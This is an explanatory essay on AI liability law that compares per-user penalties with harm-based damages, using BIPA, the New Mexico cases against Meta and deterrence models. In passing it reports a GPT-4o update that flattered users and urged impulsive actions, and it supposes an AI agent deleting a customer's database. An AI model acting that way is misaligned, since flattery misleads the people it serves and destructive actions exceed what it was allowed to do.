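# Should liability for AI failures scale with the number of users exposed?

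## What it means for liability to grow with the number of users

Liability is a legal duty to pay, either to compensate for a loss or as a penalty for breaking a law. When a company runs one artificial intelligence (AI) model for hundreds of millions of people and the model fails, the company may owe money for each person the failure reached, for the losses it caused, or for either of these up to a fixed cap. American law uses each of these measures in some areas, and courts have only begun to decide which of them suits AI.

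Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to a chatbot, and 100 million people use it before the developer withdraws it. Almost all of them come to no harm, but fifty act on dangerous medical advice and suffer injuries that cost them an average of $2 million each in treatment, lost earnings and pain. The developer has caused those fifty people $100 million in losses. It is much less clear whether it owes anything for exposing the other 99,999,950 users to the faulty product.

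The liability rule affects more than the damages owed for a single accident, because developers know the rule in advance and plan around it. They have limited time and staff for testing, which they can spend on common trivial failures, which harm many people slightly, or on rare severe failures, which cause death, serious injury or very large losses.

### People exposed, violations and people harmed

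Liability "per user" can loosely mean liability per exposed user, per violation, or per person harmed. An exposed user is anyone who used the system, or whom it reached, while it had the failure, whether or not they were harmed. A violation is a single breach of a law, and one person may suffer many. A person harmed is someone who had an actual loss. For the same event, these counts can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

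In a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the size of the penalty depended on how many teenagers were counted. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company for failing to protect children from sexual predators on its platforms, and in March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, which allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The state asked for more than $2 billion. Its lawyers multiplied $5,000 by two counts and by 208,700, the average number of teenage users, MLex reported. The jury kept the $5,000 and the two counts but found only 37,500 violations on each, for a total of $375 million, according to the Expert Institute. One juror told reporters that the panel had compromised on how many teenagers the platforms had affected, DW reported. The state's figure was more than five times the jury's solely because of the difference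 in the count, and neither sum depended on what any particular teenager had lost. Meta said it would appeal.

The US Supreme Court distinguished exposure from harm more strictly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had placed alerts in people's files that linked them to a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. A group of 8,185 people sued. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the agency had sent third parties reports containing the alert for only 1,853 of them. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in the file, and the Court held that a mere risk of future harm gave them no right to sue for damages. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the violation of a private right had historically been enough to bring a case. Applied to the faulty update, the majority's reasoning would let the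 fifty recover damages but bar nearly everyone else from suing for them, at least in federal court.

### The three rules as formulas

Let N be the number of exposed users and s a fixed dollar amount per exposed user. Let m be the number of people harmed, ℓ₁, ..., ℓₘ their individual losses, and L the total of those losses. Let K be a dollar cap that the law sets in advance. The last column of the table applies each rule to the faulty update, using invented values of $10 for s and $40 million for K.

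| Rule | What the developer pays | The faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-scaled penalty | s × N | $10 × 100 million = $1 billion |
| Harm-scaled liability | L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ | 50 × $2 million = $100 million |
| Capped liability | the smaller of L and K | $40 million |

When a statute sets a penalty for each violation, the number of violations replaces N, as in the Meta case. A legislature can also set a cap, K, on a penalty that scales with reach, so the developer pays the smaller of s × N and K.

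Harm-scaled liability also grows with the number of users. If every exposed user runs the same small risk of injury, doubling the number of users doubles the losses on average. In the example, the losses come to $1 per exposed user, so a penalty of $1 per user would cost the developer as much as paying for the injuries. The two rules give different results when the risk per user changes. If the next faulty update reaches another 100 million people and hurts nobody, L falls to zero while s × N stays the same. The dispute is therefore about whether the number of users should affect liability directly, or only through the injuries that result.

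### Who sues, and what they must prove

In an ordinary private lawsuit, an injured person sues for their own loss. If they win, the court awards compensatory damages to cover the proven loss and occasionally adds punitive damages to punish and deter. This works tolerably well for someone with a $2 million injury but badly for small losses. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that harms spread among many victims pose practical obstacles to litigation.

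A class action is one answer to that problem. One or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and a single judgment settles all the claims. Some statutes also let claimants win statutory damages, a sum set by law that they can recover without proving the size of their loss. By combining the two, private plaintiffs can enforce a penalty that grows with the number of people affected, as in the suits over biometric privacy. *TransUnion* narrowed this route. Inside Class Actions (2021) predicted that the ruling would make it harder to assemble a class around "bare violations" of a statute, since every member must now show concrete harm to recover damages. But the ruling binds only federal courts, and state courts apply their own tests of who may sue.

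A state can also sue in its own name for a civil penalty, as New Mexico did against Meta. The company pays this penalty to the state for breaking a law, and no criminal conviction is required. The state has to prove the breach, and often that it was willful, but it doesn't have to show that each violation it counts injured someone.

Private claims usually rest on negligence, which means carelessness that causes injury. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognizes. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket but is not liable in negligence, because negligence law on its own imposes no liability for merely exposing people to risk. The rules in the table correspond closely to the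 ticket, which is a fine for running the light, and to the lawsuit an injured pedestrian would bring for the loss.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the rule for defective products to the mid-twentieth century, when mass production meant that one manufacturer could injure far more people than a craftsman could, through processes that buyers could not inspect. The early cases concerned manufacturing defects, such as a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack in the glass. For design defects, most American courts now weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which brings the test close to negligence again.

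Whether an AI model is a "product" is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was no unless the software was part of a physical product. Sharkey argues that the massive scale on which AI can cause harm is a reason to classify it as a product. On that view, the number of people at risk helps determine which liability standard applies, before anyone calculates the amount owed.

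States have begun suing OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, while the question remains unsettled. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued for damages for negligence and for strict liability, on the theory that ChatGPT is a product, and for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the state's consumer law. The request for penalties does not state the number of violations, but at the maximum rate a million violations would come to $10 billion. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that eight states brought their own suits under consumer protection laws in October.

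### How liability deters

The standard account of deterrence goes back to *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand 1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller punctured the barge, and sank. The attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barge broke loose. Had he been aboard, he could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept it afloat. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless not to keep a man on board, because a careless owner could not recover the whole loss.

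Hand reasoned that the duty to guard against an accident depends on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party that omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand did not assign values to these variables, and he held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. But economists have since made the formula the starting point for a general theory of care, in which a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

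In the faulty update example, the developer estimates before release that there is a 1 percent chance the update contains the dangerous defect, which would cause $100 million in losses. The expected loss is $1 million. A further round of testing that is certain to catch the defect costs $500,000, so the developer ought to pay for it. Under strict liability, skipping the test would save the developer $500,000 but add $1 million to its expected liability, so it has a reason to test. Negligence leads to the same choice, because a court would find a developer that skipped the test careless, while a developer that ran it would owe nothing for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented.

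All this assumes that the developer would have to pay the whole loss, L, and other rules replace L with a different amount. If liability is capped at $40 million, the developer expects to pay 1 percent of that, or $400,000, and will skip the $500,000 test if it considers only its own costs. If the penalty is $10 for each of 100 million exposed users, the same developer expects to pay $10 million and would spend up to that amount to prevent an expected loss of $1 million. Real developers also care about their reputation and their customers, so these figures overstate the effect of each rule, but they do show whether it encourages less or more spending on prevention.

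### One defect, one fix

The users of a hosted AI model all share the same model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, whereas a cracked bottle injures only the person holding it and most other bottles from the same factory are sound. A mild example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, on a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous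 version, which took about a day.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them will have used the faulty version in the few days it ran. Few manufacturers have exposed so many people to a defect within two days, or removed it for all of them within a week. The number of weekly users has since passed 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

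The shared model changes both sides of Hand's comparison. Losses from a million separate small defects in a million separate products tend to average out into a fairly steady yearly cost. A defect in a shared model may cost nothing for years and then injure people everywhere in the same week. The precaution, on the other hand, is also shared. A test that catches the defect costs much the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion, and one repair protects them all. (Models that people download and run themselves are an exception, since the developer cannot call back the copies.)

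In the example, the expected loss was 1 percent of $1, or one cent, per exposed user. With 1 million users, the total is $10,000, so a $500,000 test is not worth its cost. The test breaks even at 50 million users, and at 100 million it prevents losses worth twice its cost. A rule that charges only for actual losses therefore already requires more care from a developer as its user base grows, without a charge per user, provided that the people harmed can sue and collect. The case for a separate charge on exposure has to start from losses for which people cannot sue or cannot collect.

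## The case for a fixed penalty per person exposed

Many losses go uncompensated because they are too small to sue over. In *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." The filing fee alone usually exceeds that amount. People who lose $30 bear the loss themselves, and the company that caused it keeps whatever it saved by being careless.

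Suppose the faulty chatbot update also cost each of its 100 million users $2, in wasted time and the occasional useless purchase. Those losses total $200 million, twice what the fifty injured people lost. If only the fifty sue, the developer pays for a third of the damage. Before release, when the chance of the defect was 1 percent, the expected loss was $3 million but the developer's expected bill was only $1 million. It would have refused to pay $2 million for a test that was well worth the cost. A penalty of $2 per exposed user raises the expected bill to $3 million, which gives the developer a reason to run the test.

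By the same arithmetic, the penalty per exposed user should be U / N, where U is the total of the losses that nobody recovers. Here that is $200 million divided by 100 million people, or $2. If violators often escape, the penalty has to be larger. When only one violation in ten is penalized, for example, it has to be $20 per user to have the same effect. Even $20 is far below the $1,000 or $5,000 that some American statutes allow. At $1,000 per exposed user and with certain enforcement, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion over a defect with an expected cost of $3 million, and might sensibly decide not to release the product.

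Lawyers can pool small claims in a class action without any fixed sum. But if each member has to prove a personal loss, the trial could break up into millions of small inquiries, and a judge may refuse to let the class go ahead. Statutory damages remove that obstacle by replacing individual proof of loss with a fixed sum per person.

### Harms that are hard to trace or to price

Larger losses can also go unpaid when nobody can tell which people the defendant harmed. In an ordinary suit, a claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. A flaw in a chatbot might raise the number of users who have a serious depressive episode this year from 10 in every 1,000 to 12. Each of the 12 could show only a one-in-six chance that the flaw caused their episode, so all of them would lose. Among 100 million users, the flaw would have caused 200,000 extra episodes,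 and the developer would pay for none of them.

In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, the judge noted evidence from both sides that genes, brain chemistry, family and neighborhood all shape mental health, and found that other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm to teenagers (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). A state that seeks a penalty for each exposed user doesn't have to identify which teenagers one platform harmed. It still ought to show that the platform harmed some of them, because the penalty would be just as large for a flaw that caused no extra illness.

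Some wrongs cause no loss that can be itemized. A worker whose employer takes a fingerprint without asking loses no wages and suffers no harm to their health. Illinois legislators acted anyway because, as they wrote in their biometric privacy law, a person can change a Social Security number but has no such recourse when biometric data leaks. Similarly, a user who joins a service because of a false promise about privacy loses the chance to make an informed choice, which has no market price. A legislature that wants to protect such interests has to choose a figure, and it makes sense to set it per person because each person has a separate interest to lose.

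There is also an argument from revenue, which applies best to deliberate misconduct. Suppose a forbidden practice earns a company 50 cents per user. A flat fine of $10 million will deter a company with fewer than 20 million users, but one with a billion users earns $500 million from the practice and can treat the fine as a business expense. A penalty of more than 50 cents per user, if the company is sure to pay it, removes the profit at any size. Accidents are different, because a test costs much the same at any scale and the gain from skipping it need not grow with the user base. (It does grow if skipping the test gets the product to market sooner, because an extra week of sales is worth more to a larger company.)

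### Illinois sets a price for a fingerprint

Illinois put these arguments into practice with its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know who would end up with their prints. Under BIPA, a company must give people written notice and get their written consent before it collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the eye, hand or face. Private individuals can sue to enforce the law. The law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) puts statutory damages at up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and up to $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees.

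For a decade it was unclear whether a claimant had to show an injury beyond the violation itself. The Illinois Supreme Court settled the question in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). A fourteen-year-old boy on a school trip had given the amusement park his thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother said that nobody had told the family how the company would use it or asked for written consent. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The court held that she could sue because the violation of her son's rights under the act was enough.

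*Rosenbach* did not settle what counted as one violation. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned a fingerprint each time they viewed their pay stubs or used a computer. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle had estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee. According to Sidley, the majority recognized the potential for "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature.

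Counting each scan as a violation in *Cothron* made White Castle's liability depend on how often its employees checked their pay. The dissenters argued that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, since the company already has it by the second scan. That seems right as a matter of deterrence, because the case for a fixed penalty depends on losses that nobody recovers, and the five-hundredth scan of the same finger adds almost nothing to them.

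In August 2024, Illinois amended the act. A company that repeatedly collects or discloses the same person's biometric data by the same method now commits a single violation and owes that person at most one recovery. For 9,500 employees at $1,000 each, that comes to $9.5 million instead of $17 billion. White Castle settled its case that year for about $9.4 million.

The legislature did not specify whether the amendment applied to pending lawsuits. Three federal trial judges held that it did not, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. On April 1, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reversed all three in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* Under Illinois law, a change to remedies applies to pending cases, while a change to substantive rights does not. The court reasoned that the legislature had rewritten only the section on damages and had not changed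 companies' duties. It added that judges had always had discretion over BIPA damages, so the amendment took away nothing that the plaintiffs had been guaranteed. The ruling determined whether Reginald Clay, one of the plaintiffs, could seek damages for one scan or for 1,500, as Mondaq reports. At $5,000 per scan, his claim alone could have been worth $7.5 million.

*Clay* decides the question only for federal courts in the region, because Illinois courts are free to read their own state's law differently. Mondaq notes that several state courts had already held that the amendment did not apply to pending cases, and soon after *Clay* the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote that the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue. Only the Illinois Supreme Court can resolve the question for state courts, although *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz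 and Moore, June 2026) described *Clay* as resolving a critical question for employers.

Defendants would rather be in federal court, where the cap on older claims is now settled. But federal courts generally hear disputes under state law only above a minimum value, which is $75,000 for an ordinary suit between citizens of different states. Thompson Coburn warns that the smaller damages may affect whether a BIPA claim qualifies. A claim worth $5,000 falls short, so a company that argues for the cap may weaken its own case for being in federal court.

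### How companies responded

BIPA produced large payments. Facebook had used face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, and in 2021 a judge approved its $650 million settlement with Illinois users. Nearly 1.6 million people claimed a share, worth at least $345 each. The first BIPA case to reach a jury was against the freight railroad BNSF, which had scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its rail yards. In 2022 the jury found 45,600 violations, one per driver, and the award was $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. The judge later threw out that sum because damages under the act are discretionary, and the railroad settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver.

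Employers that use fingerprint time clocks now commonly ask workers to sign a consent form. White Castle introduced one in 2018, ten years after the act and around when lawsuits became frequent. The act requires a signed form, but a signature is weak evidence that workers have more control, because someone who needs the job will usually sign.

Some companies kept products and features out of Illinois. In 2018 Google did not offer a popular tool there that matched selfies to faces in museum paintings. Sony did not sell Aibo, its robot dog that recognizes faces, in the state. In 2022 Meta switched off some augmented-reality effects in Illinois and Texas. It said the effects did not use face recognition, but that it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. If Meta was right about the technology, Illinois users lost a harmless feature because the possible penalty was so large.

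The clearest change came in November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the Illinois settlement, when Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook cited concerns about the technology's place in society and uncertainty about regulation. The timing suggests that BIPA contributed, but the company faced many other pressures, so we can't know whether it would have shut the system down without the law.

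Texas offers a rough comparison. Its 2009 biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, five times the Illinois maximum, but only the state attorney general can sue. The first suit came in 2022, against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Texas went thirteen years without a suit despite its higher penalty, while private plaintiffs in Illinois brought many. This is fairly good evidence that a fixed sum gets people to sue over losses they would otherwise have ignored. The evidence that it made anyone's biometric data safer is much weaker, since the settlements, consent forms and missing features show only that companies wanted to avoid being sued.

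### Counting teenagers in New Mexico

In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, the law set the penalty amount and the jury had to decide how many times to apply it. The jury chose 37,500 for each of two counts, which at $5,000 each produced the $375 million verdict. The state had demanded more than $2 billion, based on an estimate of all Meta's monthly users under 18 in New Mexico. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* gives that estimate as 207,800. The correct figure is almost certainly 208,700, which appears in Lee (2026), in *One in three teens 'experienced problematic use' of Meta platforms*, in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) and in MLex's account. KANW seems to have swapped two digits, a difference of $9 million at $10,000 per teenager.

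Bloomberg Government reported that the state's lawyer, Linda Singer, also offered the jury a smaller total of $1.3 billion, based on an estimate that 21 percent of teenage users had experienced harm. Applying the 21 percent to both counts would give only about $438 million. The $1.3 billion fits if the state charged one count for every teenage user and the other only for those harmed, in which case the total would reflect both exposure and harm.

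The judge instructed the jury to count only some of the platform's users. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. A teenager who knew the risks and would have used Instagram regardless did not count. Under that instruction, the penalty applied to each young person whose decision the deception had changed, so the verdict is a weaker precedent for charging per person exposed than it is reputed to be.

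No one could measure that number directly, which helps explain why the jurors compromised on it. They did not compromise on the penalty for each teenager, and one juror, Linda Payton, said she thought each child was worth the maximum, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jurors settled on 37,500, about 18 percent of the state's user estimate, which is close to the 21 percent that Singer gave as the share harmed. They may have started from Singer's figure, though they did not explain their number in court.

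Even the count of 208,700 users was uncertain. KANW describes 37,500 as a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of only about 150,000. Some teenagers probably had several accounts, and others may have been visiting from out of state. The state said the count came from Meta, Quartz reported. An expert said at trial that, according to Meta's internal data, Instagram alone had between about 135,000 and just over 250,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 from 2018 to 2024. At $10,000 per teenager, the penalty would range from about $1.35 billion to $2.5 billion.

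The $375 million penalty did not frighten investors. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 4,000 times the penalty, and its shares rose 5 percent in early after-hours trading following the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This supports the revenue argument to a degree, because a sum that would ruin most companies was minor for one with billions of users worldwide. But the penalty covered only one small state, and other states have their own claims.

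In May, the judge heard a second phase of the case without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. In August 2026 he ruled that it had, and ordered the company to pay $567 million toward repairing the damage. He calculated this sum differently, starting with an expert's plan for prevention, screening and treatment. He then cut the period covered to five years, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the total to reflect Meta's share of the market. He also ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its AI chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, but the judge held that misuse by teenagers was to be expected. After the August order, Meta said it would keep defending itself, according to Fortune (2026).

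### Forty-four million violations

New Mexico won a second case against Meta in the autumn of 2026, and this time the count of violations came much closer to measuring exposure alone. The state had sued over Facebook's promises about privacy and the policing of content, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from millions of users. Jurors found that 26 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, then multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026). *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports a total of 43,899,720 deceptive violations, plus five of a more serious kind. New Mexico has about 2.1 million residents, so the jury found roughly 21 violations per resident.

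At $5,000 each, the violations came to $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the law would justify that amount but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion, and the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. The state's lawyers argued that only a sum large enough to move the share price would change Meta's behavior (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Meta's shares were up 2 percent after the announcement.

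The table shows how much the choice of count matters in the two cases. The totals use the full $5,000, without the judge's reduction. The second and last rows are calculated from figures reported at trial or in the judge's order, and the court adopted neither total.

| Case and method of counting | Violations | Total at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety: every monthly user under 18, on both counts | 417,400 | $2.1 billion |
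| Child safety: every such user on one count, 21 percent on the other | about 252,500 | $1.3 billion |
| Child safety: the jury's estimate, on both counts | 75,000 | $375 million |
| Facebook privacy: each misleading statement times its potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |
| Facebook privacy: each New Mexican whose data reached an app tied to misuse | at least 1.1 million | at least $5.5 billion |

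A count of potential listeners is hard to defend on any of the grounds for a fixed penalty. Someone who never heard a promise about privacy did not rely on it and lost nothing by it. Meta's lawyer told the court that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Jones that this was the judgment's most vulnerable point on appeal. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to counting the same person repeatedly: "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" *Cothron* raised the same problem with scans instead of statements. Illinois legislators solved it by allowing one recovery per person. In New Mexico, a judge had to choose a lower total, which Meta also argues is an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

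The 1.1 million people in the last row are a better basis for a penalty. Hendricks reports that apps tied to misuse accessed the data of at least that many New Mexicans, and Facebook had promised to tell people when this happened but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Each of those people had an interest that an ordinary lawsuit was unlikely to vindicate. A penalty of $5,000 per person would still have been enormous in total, but each $5,000 would have been for a wrong done to an identifiable person.

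### People for whom the risk came to nothing

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* blocks many private claims of this sort in federal court. The jury had awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages for false alerts in their credit files, over $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages, and the Supreme Court then ruled that the 6,332 people whose alerts had never been sent out could recover nothing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. There was little evidence that these people even knew about the alerts. A chatbot user who receives dangerous medical advice and ignores it is in much the same position.

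The ruling is less of an obstacle to claims in which the exposure is itself the injury. The majority accepted that a harm can be concrete without costing money if it closely resembles a wrong that courts have long recognized, such as the disclosure of private information. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a year before *TransUnion*, the Seventh Circuit let a worker bring a BIPA claim over a vending machine that took her fingerprint, because the company had denied her the chance to give or refuse informed consent. On that reasoning, a developer that secretly stored its users' voiceprints could face a federal class action by all of them.

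State courts, which *TransUnion* does not bind, can hear claims from people who suffered no concrete harm. One did so in *Rosenbach*, where the boy's thumbprint had caused him no trouble. Justice Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company might have gained little by winning. Congress can still create a right to statutory damages, and if federal courts refuse to hear the claims, state courts may become the only place to bring them. Businesses generally prefer federal court, so some defendants could end up worse off than if the company had lost.

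Attorneys general can sue even more easily, since a state that enforces its own law in its own courts doesn't need a plaintiff with a concrete injury. New Mexico filed its child safety case against Meta in 2023. Meta soon moved the case to federal court, but it returned to Santa Fe and went to trial there.

A penalty that the state collects does not compensate the people exposed, however. New Mexico's constitution dedicates the money from its consumer protection penalties to school construction and other capital projects, according to Hendricks. The penalty deters the developer equally whoever receives the money. But the fifty people seriously injured by the faulty update would still have to sue for their $100 million, and a developer that had already paid the state $10 for each of 100 million users would have $1 billion less to pay them.

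## The case for liability equal to the harm done

Under a harm-scaled rule, the developer of the faulty chatbot update pays the fifty injured people for their losses and owes nothing else. The economic argument for the rule is that it also leads developers to take about the right amount of care, without a legislature or regulator having to calculate that amount.

### Why a developer that pays for everything takes enough care

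Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends an amount x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability q(x) of an accident that causes losses L. Society bears the cost of the care and the cost of the accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + q(x) × L.

Under strict liability, the company pays for care and also pays L whenever an accident happens, so it wants to minimize the same sum out of self-interest.

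The table applies this to testing an AI model. As with the faulty update, a defect that testing misses costs an average of $1 per user, and a given level of testing costs the same however many users there are. Each entry in the last three columns is the cost of testing plus the expected harm. The testing costs and probabilities are invented.

| Testing | Cost | Chance of releasing the defect | Total, 10 million users | Total, 100 million users | Total, 1 billion users |
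|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Thorough | $300,000 | 0.1% | $310,000 | $400,000 | $1.3 million |
| Exhaustive | $1 million | 0.02% | $1.002 million | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

With only a thousand users, the expected harm from not testing is $10. The cheapest choice is to skip the extra testing with 10 million users, test thoroughly with 100 million, and test exhaustively with a billion. A developer that pays for all the harm will choose the cheapest option in each column, so it will test more as it gains users, even without a legal rule based on the number of users.

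Harm can also grow faster than the number of users. If a chatbot gives one person a bad investment tip, that person loses some money, but if a million people get the same tip, their trades move the price and all of them lose more. Liability based on losses would automatically cover this extra harm, while a fixed penalty per user would not unless someone adjusted the rate.

A careful developer would choose the same tests under negligence, provided that the court knows what reasonable care is. Shavell points out that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out the best level of care and observe what the company did. His example of care that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much of the work of making an AI model safe is similarly hard to observe, such as how seriously staff take a tester's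 vague complaint. A company that pays only when a court finds it careless has little reason to spend money on care that the court can't observe.

Negligence also fails to discourage activities that are harmful even when done carefully. A companionship feature might earn a developer $5 million a year but cause $8 million in injuries, even after the developer takes every worthwhile precaution. The developer would owe nothing under negligence and keep the feature, but under strict liability it would lose $3 million a year and withdraw it.

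Withdrawing the feature is the right result only if its revenue reflects its value. If users would have paid $10 million more than they do, society gains $15 million from the feature and loses $8 million, so strict liability would remove a feature worth keeping. This is a serious objection for AI products, many of which are free or cheap. It may also influence judges. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Claimants would then have to prove carelessness while norms about reasonable AI safety are still forming, though Calo thinks negligence liability can push companies toward better testing.

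Users can prevent some accidents too. Someone who expects full compensation has less financial reason to check a chatbot's advice about a drug dose. Shavell would let the company pay less or nothing when the victim was careless. Few people risk their health because they expect to win a lawsuit, so this defense matters more for financial losses.

### When only some of the harm leads to payment

The argument so far assumes that everyone harmed will sue and win. Many will not, because they never connect their injury to the chatbot, can't afford to wait for a trial, or lack the evidence. If only a fraction p of the harm leads to payment, the developer will expect to pay only p times the total harm.

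Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) proposes correcting this by dividing the harm by p. If only ten of the fifty injured users sue successfully, p is one in five, and ordinary compensation comes to $20 million. At a 1 percent chance of the defect, the expected bill is $200,000, so the developer will skip the $500,000 test. Under the proposed rule, each of the ten receives $2 million divided by one-fifth, or $10 million, of which $8 million is punitive damages. The total is again $100 million, which raises the expected bill to $1 million, so the developer runs the test.

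On this theory, the size of punitive damages should depend mainly on how likely the company was to escape liability. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer has a reason to sue and good evidence, so compensation is enough. A chatbot that slightly worsens many people's health can do far more damage without anyone suing, and would call for a large multiplier on damages even if the developer had only been careless. Courts instead look at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which Polinsky and Shavell see as in tension with deterrence. They do allow for punitive damages against malicious acts, to take away gains that society has no interest in protecting.

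Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) shows that dividing by p can go wrong because p depends on what the company does. His example is a factory with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million in damage. The factory could change its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million, with the risk still at 1 percent. The change would save society an average of $10,000, so the factory should make it if it costs less than that. The table shows how much the change would save the factory in expected liability.

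| Chance of paying after a leak, before and after the change | Multiplier | Factory's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% before, 100% after | none | $10,000 |
| 25% before, 25% after | none | $2,500 |
| 25% before, 25% after | 4 | $10,000 |
| 25% before, 10% after | none | $10,000 |
| 25% before, 10% after | 4 | $40,000 |
| 25% before, 5% after | none | $12,500 |

If the factory's chance of paying stays at 25 percent even when it behaves better, it saves too little by doing so, and multiplying damages by four fixes the problem. But better behavior may also make the factory less likely to be sued or to lose in court. If its chance of paying falls to 10 percent, the extra saving exactly offsets the weak enforcement, and multiplying damages by four would make the factory willing to spend up to $40,000 on a change worth $10,000. If the chance falls to 5 percent, even ordinary compensation makes the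 factory too careful.

A court could avoid this by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant. The factory that improved would then face a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million for a $5 million leak, while the one that did nothing would pay $24 million for a $6 million leak. Both factories would have the right incentives, but it is hard to imagine a jury agreeing to punish the better factory twice as heavily. Craswell concludes that a single multiplier for all defendants should usually be lower than 1/p.

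For AI developers, p could move in the other direction. A company that keeps detailed records of its tests and incidents is easier to sue because the records give future claimants evidence. If better records and the improvements that come from them raise the chance of paying from 10 to 25 percent in Craswell's example, the factory's expected liability rises from $6,000 to $12,500 even though the leak does less damage. The company then has a reason to stay ignorant, and the argument for a multiplier that corrects for it is strong. A rule requiring companies to keep and disclose incident records might solve the problem more directly.

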